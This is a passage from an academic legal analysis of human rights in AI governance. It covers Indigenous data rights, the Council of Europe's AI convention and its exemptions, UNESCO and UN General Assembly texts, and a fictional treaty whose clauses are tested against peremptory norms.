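Indigenous peoples are a test case for both arguments, because most live in states that others control. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, gives them the right to self-determination in Article 3. Article 4 describes autonomy in their internal and local affairs, and Article 46 rules out breaking up existing states, so the Declaration mainly concerns internal self-determination. Article 31 gives them the right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions. The Declaration is soft law. The four states that voted against it (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) all endorsed it later.

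Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows what such control can mean for AI. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of people reading Māori aloud and used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition system. It declined to give them to large technology companies and wrote a licence that requires uses of the data to benefit Māori. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained on web audio that included more than 1,300 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had no right to build on the language without the people's permission.

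Te Hiku's claim over its own recordings is strong, because the speakers gave them for an agreed purpose. A claim over every recording of the language is harder to defend, since a Māori singer may want her songs in a training set and no single body speaks for all Māori. In 2025 the IEEE, an engineering organization that sets technical standards, published a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. Following it would help a developer find out whose permission to seek, but the practice is voluntary and does not specify who within a people may give that permission.

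Suppose forty states, including New Zealand, agree by treaty that developers may train AI systems on anything available online. Under Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states are to consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. Governments generally deny that this gives Indigenous peoples a veto. The treaty would be valid even if New Zealand had not consulted Māori, because the Declaration is not binding and New Zealand, unlike Morocco in Western Sahara, would be making a treaty for its own territory.

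The Waitangi Tribunal, which examines claims that New Zealand's government has broken its 1840 treaty with Māori, found in 2021 that the government had not adequately protected Māori interests in data when it accepted the digital trade rules of a Pacific trade agreement. The tribunal could not annul the agreement, which remained in force. An AI treaty would be better if it exempted Indigenous data unless the community concerned agreed to its use. Developers would lose little, since these are mostly small collections, and the decision would stay with the people it affects most.

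The same limits apply to Indigenous authorities. In 1978 the US Supreme Court declined to let Julia Martinez challenge a Santa Clara Pueblo rule that denied membership to her children because she had married outside the tribe, but admitted the children of men who had done so. The court had a serious reason, to protect tribal self-government from federal judges. But Article 44 of the Declaration guarantees its rights equally to women and men, and Article 46 requires those who exercise them to respect everyone's human rights. A tribal council may therefore refuse to let a company train a model on the community's stories, but it could not use self-determination to justify making a community archive's AI system suppress the testimony of women who accuse tribal leaders of abuse.

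## Human rights and exemptions in the Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have negotiated one binding agreement on AI and human rights, which gives some evidence of what they will commit to. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council, which has 46 member states and includes the European Court of Human Rights, is separate from the EU. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, also took part in the negotiations.

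### What the parties promise

Article 4 contains the AI convention's central duty, which requires each party to ensure that AI activities, from a system's design to its retirement, are consistent with its human rights obligations under international and domestic law. Article 5, on democracy and the rule of law, is weaker because it only requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including independent courts, and that seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely.

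The convention sets out seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Most require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government whose existing laws are adequate need not pass new ones. According to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), administrative measures may be enough. The report is the best public guide to what the negotiators meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

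The articles on remedies are more specific. If a welfare agency uses an AI system to refuse a disability benefit, Article 14 requires the state to ensure that the agency documents the system, that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to a competent authority. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards, and the drafters gave human review as an example. But these duties cover only systems that significantly affect human rights, and the duty to provide information covers only decisions that the AI system made or "substantially informed". Each party decides what these phrases mean, within the limits of human-rights law. A government might argue that a system which only ranks claims for a caseworker falls below the threshold.

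Article 16 requires parties to have measures for identifying, preventing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into levels of risk, but the convention leaves this to the parties. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they differ because the convention is more abstract, which does not necessarily make its obligations weaker.

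The article's last paragraph requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, each party decides whether a use is incompatible, and whether to respond with a ban or something milder. Most of the negotiating states were democracies that already shared several human-rights treaties, yet the text they produced names no forbidden uses. This suggests that a worldwide list of things AI must never do would be hard to agree on.

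Enforcement is weak too. Each party must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance at home, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. Parties to a dispute must try to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The AI convention has no equivalent of the Genocide Convention clause that let The Gambia take Myanmar to the ICJ.

### New duties but no new rights

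The drafters wrote in the explanatory report that they did not intend any provision to create new human rights. Stoyanova shows that the first published drafts went further, giving people affected by AI the right to see relevant records, to have human review and to know that they were dealing with a machine. A new draft in July 2023 removed most of these rights. The final text replaces the right to know with a duty on each party to "seek to ensure" that people are notified, "as appropriate for the context".

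The AI convention adds some duties, and its explanatory report refers to "specific new obligations" in Article 14. These duties are mainly procedural ones, such as keeping records of a system and giving people the information they need to challenge it, and they protect rights that come from outside the convention.

As a result, a party's obligations depend heavily on the treaties it has already joined. The United States, for example, has never ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 18 requires parties to take account of children's rights in accordance with domestic law and "applicable international obligations". The drafters mentioned domestic law particularly with states that had not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child in mind. Two parties could therefore both comply with Article 18 while giving children quite different protection.

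A 2020 Council of Europe study gave three reasons for this approach: detailed rules might be premature, states would join a looser treaty more readily, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the flexibility when his country signed, as Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports. Stoyanova expects the principles to help courts develop human-rights law. This is realistic in Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties, but it is much less likely to help people in Canada, Japan or the United States, where that court has no jurisdiction.

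Article 21 at least prevents the AI convention from reducing existing protection, since nobody may interpret the treaty as limiting or derogating from human rights that a party already guarantees. Parties also cannot make reservations, apart from one for federal states. A treaty with these clauses is very unlikely to conflict with a peremptory norm, but it is harder to judge how much the treaty leaves out.

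### Security, defence and research

The public record does not show which governments wanted each exemption, so claims about particular governments are hard to check. The drafting group met in confidence, and when Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the secretariat replied that they were not publicly accessible. The Council of Europe has kept negotiations confidential since the 1960s, so the secrecy does not suggest that anyone had something unusual to hide. Stoyanova relays the complaint that the involvement of states such as the United States weakened the safeguards and excluded civil society. According to the Council of Europe, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Both accounts could be true if the observers attended the plenary sessions but not the drafting group.

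A party need not apply the AI convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whether an agency or a private contractor carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. The drafters explained that the convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and that it covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses.

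The phrase "related to" is broad. Unlike some trade treaties, the clause does not make a party's own opinion decisive, but this may matter little when no court has the job of reviewing that opinion. Šišková and Medvedieva, in *International Human Rights Law and International Humanitarian Law*, point to the European Court of Human Rights as a check, because it requires a fair balance between security and rights. They think this leaves governments very little discretion, which seems too optimistic. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court gave states wide discretion to decide whether they need to intercept communications in bulk. It was stricter about how they do so, and found the British safeguards inadequate.

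The AI convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" without conditions. The drafters noted that other international law still applies, so an army that uses AI to choose targets must obey humanitarian law. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but they need not publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol.

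The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which puts national defence outside the organization's remit. That origin explains the exclusion better than it justifies it, because the Statute evidently does not stop a Council of Europe treaty from protecting people against soldiers. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), the Council's own European Court of Human Rights applied the European Convention on Human Rights to British soldiers who had killed civilians in Iraq.

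The AI convention does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A police laboratory testing face recognition on volunteers' photographs is probably exempt, but one testing it on a crowd at a railway station is not. For exempt research, the convention still calls on parties to enable supervised testing and requires them, as appropriate, to share information about risks the research reveals. The drafters added that researchers must follow human-rights law and professional standards, and that a system, including its design, must in principle comply with the convention once it becomes available.

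The research exemption is the easiest to defend, because most experiments harm nobody and the exception for risky tests covers many that might. But it is unclear whether a system counts as "available for use" when only the developer's own staff use it. If it does not, a developer could run a powerful system internally for a long time before most of the treaty's duties applied.

### The choice over private companies

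The Council of Europe's AI convention applies fully to private companies that act on behalf of public authorities, such as a contractor that screens visa applications. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. A party cannot choose to do nothing, but the explanatory report allows voluntary measures.

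The first draft of the convention, in June 2022, applied to AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out. The July 2023 draft dropped this direct regulation of companies, and no later version restored it.

Only three signatories had made declarations by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The others can wait until they ratify to do so.

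| Signatory | Declared approach to private companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | Will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors |
| EU | Will apply them to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU, by implementing its AI Act |
| Ukraine | Will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify |

Norway's promise is the broadest because it does not tie the obligations to any one statute. The EU's is more definite, since the AI Act sets out what companies must do, but it is narrower. A European company that sells surveillance software only to foreign governments seems to fall outside the EU's declaration, although other European laws, such as export controls, may apply.

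Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish between applying the treaty's obligations to companies and taking other measures. The difference could still matter to someone whose bank uses AI to refuse her a loan. If the decision significantly affects her human rights, Norway would have to ensure that she can get enough information to contest it. Ukraine could argue that a voluntary code for banks was an appropriate measure, and she would then have the much harder task of showing that the code fell short of the treaty's purpose. Ukraine's declaration does not prevent it from passing a strict law.

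### One ratification in two years

None of these duties is in force yet. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, and Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June, according to separate notices from the Council of Europe (2026). On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl still listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Some commercial websites wrongly state that the treaty has been in force since November 2025.

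The AI convention needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but is not a member, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including three members. The convention then takes more than three months to enter into force. If the last of the four ratified in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. Until then, the law of treaties only requires signatories to avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose, unless they make clear that they don't intend to join.

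The treaty is therefore better evidence of what governments will sign than of what they will accept as binding. The signatories are also far from representative of the world's states. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No African state has signed. Even a party that ratifies can leave on about three months' notice, whereas no state can withdraw from a peremptory norm.

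### What the exemptions leave unprotected

The exemptions leave certain activities to other law without permitting them. If a security service used AI to choose which detainees to torture, its government would be exempt from the treaty's duties on AI but still bound by the peremptory ban on torture.

People have much less protection where no peremptory norm applies. Suppose the United States ratified the AI convention and one of its intelligence agencies used AI to read the private messages of a teacher in Peru. The national-security exemption would cover the agency, and privacy is not on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, but the United States has long argued that the Covenant does not apply outside its own territory. The Human Rights Committee disagrees but cannot force the United States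 to accept its view. In practice the teacher would depend mostly on American law, which gives foreigners abroad little protection from surveillance.

The exemptions also matter where a peremptory norm does apply. Suppose a security service's AI system puts travellers on a watchlist because of their ethnic origin. The ban on racial discrimination applies even if the system is secret, but it does not clearly require the service to keep records or tell travellers anything. A traveller who misses her flight may not know whether or why an AI system flagged her. The AI convention would normally require records, risk assessment and a way to complain, but the security exemption removes these requirements. Human-rights treaties may fill part of the gap by requiring an effective remedy, but the traveller can hardly use one if she does not know she has been wronged.

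Governments have good reasons to keep some security systems secret, since a published watchlist would warn the people on it. But the negotiators could have exempted these systems from public disclosure and still required agencies to test and document them. Article 14 already provides for giving information to "bodies authorised to access" it. An independent inspector with access to a watchlist's records could discover discrimination without revealing the list to anyone else.

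## Human rights in UNESCO and UN General Assembly texts on AI

Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, but nearly every government has endorsed at least one UN text on AI that refers to human rights. These texts are soft law, so they matter mainly as evidence of what governments accept. The strength of that evidence depends on whether governments treated human rights as a condition AI must meet, an aim, or one consideration among several.

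### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI on 23 November 2021. Two years earlier, they had asked for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation", according to the published text. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, while a UNESCO convention needs a two-thirds majority and then ratification. Members had to submit the Recommendation to their national authorities within a year, but they apply it "on a voluntary basis".

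UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) describes a draft with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The first value is human rights and dignity, and the others are a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. When values conflict, governments are to weigh them "in compliance with human rights and fundamental freedoms", so rights also constrain how the values are balanced. The draft still permits the limits on rights that human-rights law already allows, which must be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

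UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence uses weaker verbs for specific practices than for general principles. It says that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout an AI system's life, but that AI systems "should not" be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Recommendation is voluntary, so neither verb is binding, but governments kept the stronger one for a principle that none of them would openly dispute and used the weaker one for practices that some of them engage in. China, for example, joined in adopting the Recommendation while its police were running the data platform in Xinjiang.

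UNESCO states that 193 members adopted the Recommendation by acclamation. These were not the same 193 states that belong to the UN, because the United States and Israel had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took no part in the decision. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, therefore never adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026, citing, among other things, UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals.

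### Verbs in the two General Assembly resolutions

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), in March. China proposed resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), in July. The Assembly can only make recommendations on these subjects, so the resolutions create no duty, even where their wording is firm. They still show what governments were willing to urge one another to do.

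| Verb | 78/265 | 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves | To close digital divides and promote trustworthy AI for development | To close digital divides and build developing countries' capacity |
| Emphasizes that … must | Human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout a system's life | International law and human rights must be respected |
| Calls upon | States to help developing countries, and to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law | States to remove obstacles to access, and to offer a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
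| Encourages | Testing before release, impact assessments, explanations of automated decisions, and redress | Putting AI into national plans with full respect for human rights, and countering racism and algorithmic bias |

In both resolutions, the actions the Assembly "resolves" to take concern development, and respect for human rights is a condition that "must" be met in the process. But the Assembly only encourages most of the measures that would put this condition into practice, such as impact assessments and redress, and in 78/265 it does so only "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities.

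However, the verb a text uses does not determine the legal force of the underlying norm. In resolution 78/311, the General Assembly only encourages states to counteract racism in AI, but the ban on racial discrimination remains peremptory because its force comes from outside the resolution. Similarly, using "must" cannot turn a right into a peremptory norm.

### The call to stop using some systems

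The most important words are in paragraph 5 of the American-led resolution, 78/265. The Assembly calls on states and, where applicable, others to "refrain from or cease the use" of an AI system if it is "impossible" to run it without breaking international human rights law, or if it creates "undue risks" to people's rights, especially the rights of those in vulnerable situations.

In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already urged states to ban AI applications that could not comply with human-rights law. In the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*, governments recognized that certain applications of new technology "are not compatible" with that law. The 2024 resolution calls on them to act on this. *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*,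 by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, strongly commends the wording and welcomes its application to companies as well as states.

But the clause covers less than it seems to. Very few systems are *impossible* to operate lawfully. Face recognition can pick protesters out of a crowd, but it can also unlock a phone, so a government could say that its use is one of the lawful ones. "Undue risks" is broader, but it implies that some risks to human rights are acceptable and does not specify who decides which ones. The Assembly also asks states only to stop using such systems, not to stop building or selling them, although it lists design and sale among the stages of an AI system's life. A country that exported surveillance software to a dictatorship could claim to have complied with the clause as written.

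China's resolution has no such clause, though it reaffirms 78/265 as a whole. Both texts cover only non-military AI, but the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, affirms that human-rights law applies to autonomous weapons.

### From the Global Digital Compact to the 2026 Dialogue

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. They described the Compact as "anchored in international law, including international human rights law", and made a digital space that respects human rights one of its five objectives. Its main product on AI was a plan to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments.

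Russia tried to add a paragraph to the Pact for the Future against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, and Argentina dissociated itself from it afterwards.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses evidence without prescribing policy. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the panel's first report warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI. Governments may conclude from this warning that they need limits, but scientists cannot accept a legal norm on their behalf.

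The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United Nations lists seven themes in the Dialogue's mandate, including respect for human rights in AI. The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a text negotiated by governments.

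The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the chairs observed. The third is that respecting, protecting and promoting human rights, particularly by protecting children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". In 2024 the Assembly had written that human rights must *be respected*. A government that must only consider a right can still decide against it. Two diplomats chose the summary's words, so the change is not a retreat by 163 states, but the summary adds nothing to the 2024 text.

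Some participants had wanted much more. Civil-society groups cited resolution 78/265 when they asked the chairs to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and other uses, according to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the four areas of convergence contains a ban. The Freedom Online Coalition called for AI governance "firmly anchored" in human-rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The coalition's 41 member countries are about a fifth of the UN's membership, far short of the "very large and representative majority" needed for a new peremptory norm.

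### What adoption without a vote proves

The International Law Commission's conclusion 8 counts resolutions of international organizations among the evidence that states accept a norm as peremptory. There is also precedent for giving weight to resolutions adopted by consensus. In 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the ICJ treated governments' consent to a 1970 General Assembly declaration, also adopted without a vote, as acceptance of the ban on force it contained.

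The AI resolutions mostly point to human-rights law that already exists, whereas in 1970 governments set out the principles themselves and declared that they were "basic principles of international law". The resolutions are therefore good evidence that governments think existing human-rights law applies to AI, which matters because a government might otherwise argue that treaties from the 1960s do not cover language models. But for a rule to be peremptory, states must also accept that no agreement may set it aside, and the AI texts do not address that.

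Consensus is also limited evidence of agreement. Radio Moldova's *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution*, relaying Reuters, reports that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said after the March 2024 resolution that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". But no state had called for a vote, and a government that disliked a paragraph could safely stay silent, knowing that the text would not bind it. Many states were also silent in the UNESCO negotiation, where only 48 sent written comments on the first draft. The United States has routinely told Assembly committees that resolutions do not create rights or obligations under international law.

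The sponsors also stressed different things. Thomas-Greenfield spoke of governing AI. China's representative emphasized developing countries' lack of access to its benefits, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). The call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" in China's text is plausibly aimed at American limits on chip exports, which have little to do with discrimination against people. A brochure on the Recommendation, published by UNESCO in the Netherlands, calls it "a globally accepted legal text" but says it works by "suggesting" tasks to governments. The wording gives some support to each of these readings, which is partly why so many governments could accept the texts.

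A state that sponsors a consensus text may also stop supporting it after an election. The United States wrote the 2024 resolution to speed up progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A year later, an American delegate told the Assembly that his country "rejects and denounces" those goals. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the scientific panel, which 117 states supported. None of this withdraws American support for the paragraph on human rights.

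### The dialogue between the United States and China

On 25 and 26 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China each announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", instead of AI. The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange planned for November. Neither quoted passage mentions human rights.

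Officials have been more specific about security. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* reports that the two governments had already held a first exchange on AI during their trade talks. This may also explain the narrow agenda.

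Leaving out human rights was a choice, since such accounts can mention them. After Trump and Xi met in 2017, the White House recorded a "frank exchange of views on human rights issues". But leaving human rights out of an announcement does not set them aside. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was legitimate even though its founding memorandum dealt only with communications, and a channel for reporting a runaway AI agent may save lives without mentioning the Universal Declaration. The omission would matter more if the two governments went on to agree what AI systems should value or whom they should obey. Both endorsed the 2024 resolutions, so other states could fairly ask why the condition on human rights had disappeared.

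### Whether these texts create a floor

Soft law cannot create a peremptory norm simply because many governments endorse it. It could contribute to one if governments followed the call in General Assembly resolution 78/265 by ceasing to use particular AI systems, and explained that the law required this and that no treaty could permit otherwise. The norm would then rest on this new practice and acceptance, which the resolution would only have prompted.

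The texts record a minimum standard, but it varies between states because "international human rights law" includes treaties that some states have joined and others have not. France is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. If each country required chatbots to report users who insult the president, France would breach the Covenant's protection of free expression. China could answer that the Covenant does not bind it, and critics would have to rely on customary international law or the Universal Declaration, where China's duties are more disputed. Even with such a requirement, both countries could endorse the sentence that human rights "must be respected".

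The UNESCO and General Assembly texts on AI do not support the claim that every human right is non-negotiable in law. The human rights law they refer to lets governments limit most rights and suspend some in emergencies. States cannot agree to set aside certain prohibitions, such as those on torture and apartheid, but these prohibitions had that status before the texts existed.

The UNESCO and General Assembly texts are mainly useful for judging legitimacy. Resolution 78/265 calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law, so a government that has endorsed it can no longer say that human rights are a foreign standard for its AI systems. If the United States and China agreed to share software for tracking peaceful critics, the resolution would not make the agreement void, but any other government could condemn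 it by a standard that both had accepted.

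## Testing five possible clauses of an AI-values agreement

The following treaty is fictional. Suppose that sixty states conclude it, most of them parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It requires every AI system in their territory to:

1. sort people by ethnicity, so that the police can detain the members of one group;
2. refuse to criticize the government of any party;
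3. scan all private messages and report suspicious ones to the police;
4. apply each state's family law, even where it gives women fewer rights than men;
5. follow the parties' values in a named territory that one party occupies, whose people nobody consulted.

The most defensible verdicts seem to be these.

| Clause | Does it make the treaty void? | Does it breach another human-rights treaty without being void? | Is it illegitimate? |
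|---|---|---|---|
| Detention by ethnicity | Yes | No: it breaches several, but it is void as well | Yes |
| No criticism of governments | No | Yes, for parties to the Covenant | Yes |
| Scanning all messages | No | Almost certainly, for parties to the Covenant | Yes, as worded |
| Unequal family law | Probably not | Yes, for states bound to equality in marriage | Yes |
| Values for the occupied territory | Probably | Only if a court finds it valid | Yes |

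Not everyone would accept all of these verdicts. In the next table, the acceptance view is only about validity, while the Rawlsian and Third World answers are mainly about legitimacy.

| Position | Detention by ethnicity | No criticism | Scanning messages | Unequal family law | Occupied territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by states | Void | Valid | Valid | Valid, on disputed evidence | Probably void |
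| Moral | Void | Illegitimate, perhaps void | Illegitimate without strong safeguards | Illegitimate, arguably void | Void |
| Constitutionalist | Void | Valid but illegitimate | Valid, but judges should narrow it | Disputed | Void for all parties |
| Pluralist | Each legal order should reject it | Each order decides | Each order decides | Each order decides | Each order decides |
| Rawlsian | Illegitimate | Doubtful | Illegitimate | Doubtful | Illegitimate |
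| Third World | Illegitimate | Divided | Depends on who holds the messages | Divided | Illegitimate |

### The detention clause brings down the whole treaty

The detention clause is wrong under all six positions and conflicts with a peremptory norm even on a narrow reading of the law. Sellers (2022), in *Jus Cogens*, reports that Dire Tladi did not consider the ban on racial discrimination peremptory "as such", but thought that racial discrimination and apartheid together formed one "composite prohibition". A biased hiring rule might fall outside that prohibition, but the mass detention of an ethnic group would not. If carried out systematically, such detention would also be a crime against humanity.

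No court could interpret the clause in a way that makes it valid, because its wording includes the forbidden purpose. The whole treaty, including the other four clauses, is therefore void from the beginning.

The parties would have to release the detainees and, as far as possible, eliminate the other consequences of relying on the clause. This should include deleting the ethnic lists and withdrawing the model that produced them, because the police could otherwise use them to resume the detentions.

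Article 53 would also help someone whose private messages the police had been reading, but only because the drafters happened to include the detention clause. The parties may conclude the treaty again without that clause, so each of the other four needs its own assessment.

### Criticism and private messages

A chatbot's users have a right under Article 19 of the Covenant to seek and receive information, even though the chatbot itself has no right to free expression. States may restrict the users' right by law where necessary, for example to protect national security. A ban on all criticism of sixty governments could not meet that requirement. The Human Rights Committee has said that even heads of state are legitimately open to criticism.

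Message scanning is harder to judge because it can serve a serious purpose, such as finding images of child abuse, and because Article 17 of the Covenant prohibits only arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The main objection is that the clause covers everyone, whether or not they are suspected of a crime. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found it disproportionate to make a messaging service weaken encryption for all its users to reach a few.

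The sixty states could not use their new treaty to release themselves from the Covenant, because a pact to silence criticism would fail the conditions that Article 41 of the Vienna Convention sets for such side agreements. They could not simply leave the Covenant either, because it has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it would need the consent of all the other parties. The new treaty would still be valid, so each government would have to breach either it or the Covenant.

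On the acceptance view, both clauses are valid because states as a whole have not accepted free expression or privacy as norms that no treaty may set aside. Moral theorists reply that these rights belong to the users, so governments cannot give them away. Criddle and Fox-Decent might consider the ban on criticism void if public scrutiny is indispensable to the rule of law. They could accept some scanning if a government could justify it to the people whose messages it reads.

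Constitutionalists would ask judges to interpret both clauses in light of human rights. This might work for the scanning clause, since a court could limit what the police do with the results, but "refuse to criticize" leaves little room for interpretation. Pluralists would let each legal order decide, and the European courts would probably reject both clauses.

The articles of the Universal Declaration that Rawls was willing to count as urgent rights include Article 12, on privacy, but not Article 19, on expression. Oddly, this gives him a clearer objection to scanning messages than to suppressing criticism. But he also requires a decent government to answer dissent on its merits, which is difficult if every AI system refuses to help people express it. A government might reply that its consultation bodies still hear complaints, so it is unclear whether he would reject the ban.

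Third World critics would divide over the ban on criticism. Some governments that resented outside pressure at Bangkok might welcome a mutual ban. But it would also stop a user in Nauru from getting help with a critique of Australia, and so protect powerful governments from criticism by the people they have harmed. These critics would also ask whether scanned messages end up with companies or police in a few rich countries.

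### Unequal family law

Suppose a country lets a husband end a marriage by declaration but requires a wife to prove fault in court. An AI system that explains this law accurately does not wrong the wife, and may help her. But under the family-law clause, a family court's AI system would also have to apply the unequal rule to her petition.

The Covenant requires states to take steps to ensure equal rights when a marriage ends. CEDAW, the 1979 convention on discrimination against women, has a similar rule in Article 16, although a state with a valid reservation is exempt. A party such as Norway, whose own laws are equal, would be harder to fault, since the women disadvantaged by the clause live elsewhere.

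Lawyers disagree about whether the clause makes the treaty void, because the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms does not include a ban on sex discrimination. In 2006 Alain Pellet, then a member of the Commission, argued that only some parts of the world condemned sex discrimination. Tladi later wrote that the ban should have the same status as bans on other forms of discrimination, but he found too little explicit evidence that states accepted it as peremptory, and pointed to 55 reservations to CEDAW.

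As Sellers recounts, the legal scholar Mary Hansel replied that about a third of those reservations concerned only the settlement of disputes. The other 36 concerned Article 2 (the general duty to end discrimination), Article 9 (nationality) and Article 16 (family life). Sellers adds that 17 states objected to those reservations, and that 22 states have withdrawn or modified their reservations. CEDAW has 189 parties.

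Hansel and Sellers are right that the reservations do not prevent the norm from being peremptory, since a peremptory norm does not need unanimous acceptance. But joining CEDAW shows only that a state accepts equality as a treaty duty. Tladi was right to look for evidence that states also think no treaty could set it aside. Sellers considers it inconceivable that states would now conclude a treaty permitting sex discrimination. That is plausible for a treaty that did so openly, but governments might readily sign a clause that only promised to respect national law.

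The moral view has a problem here too, because Criddle and Fox-Decent treat the ban on systematic racial discrimination as peremptory, yet Sellers finds hardly any discussion of sex discrimination in their theory. The omission is hard to defend on their own terms. A state that ranks wives below husbands does not treat the people under its power as equals, so their theory ought to make the clause void.

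Constitutionalists disagree about this clause. Some would follow the Inter-American Court, which has declared the ban on discrimination, including sex discrimination, peremptory. Those who keep to the Commission's list would call the clause valid but illegitimate. The clause resembles pluralism in letting each state keep its own law, but Krisch wants legal orders to challenge one another, and a regional court could refuse to treat national law as final.

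Rawls's answer depends on how much of the Universal Declaration's equality in marriage he meant to count among the urgent rights. Cultural relativists would defend the clause, while Mutua would suspect governments of using culture to excuse repression. The clause leaves room for An-Na'im's method of reform through argument inside a culture, but it does nothing for women while they wait for that reform.

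The clause also has no fixed content, because it requires systems to apply whatever each state's family law is at the time. A party could later legalize forced marriages that amount to sexual slavery. Sellers notes that judges of the International Criminal Court have called the bans on rape and sexual slavery peremptory in peace as well as war. Article 53 would not apply, because the treaty did not conflict with a peremptory norm when the parties concluded it, and Article 64 would not apply, because no new norm had emerged. The best solution is to interpret "family law" as never having included laws that violate a peremptory norm.

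### Values for the occupied territory

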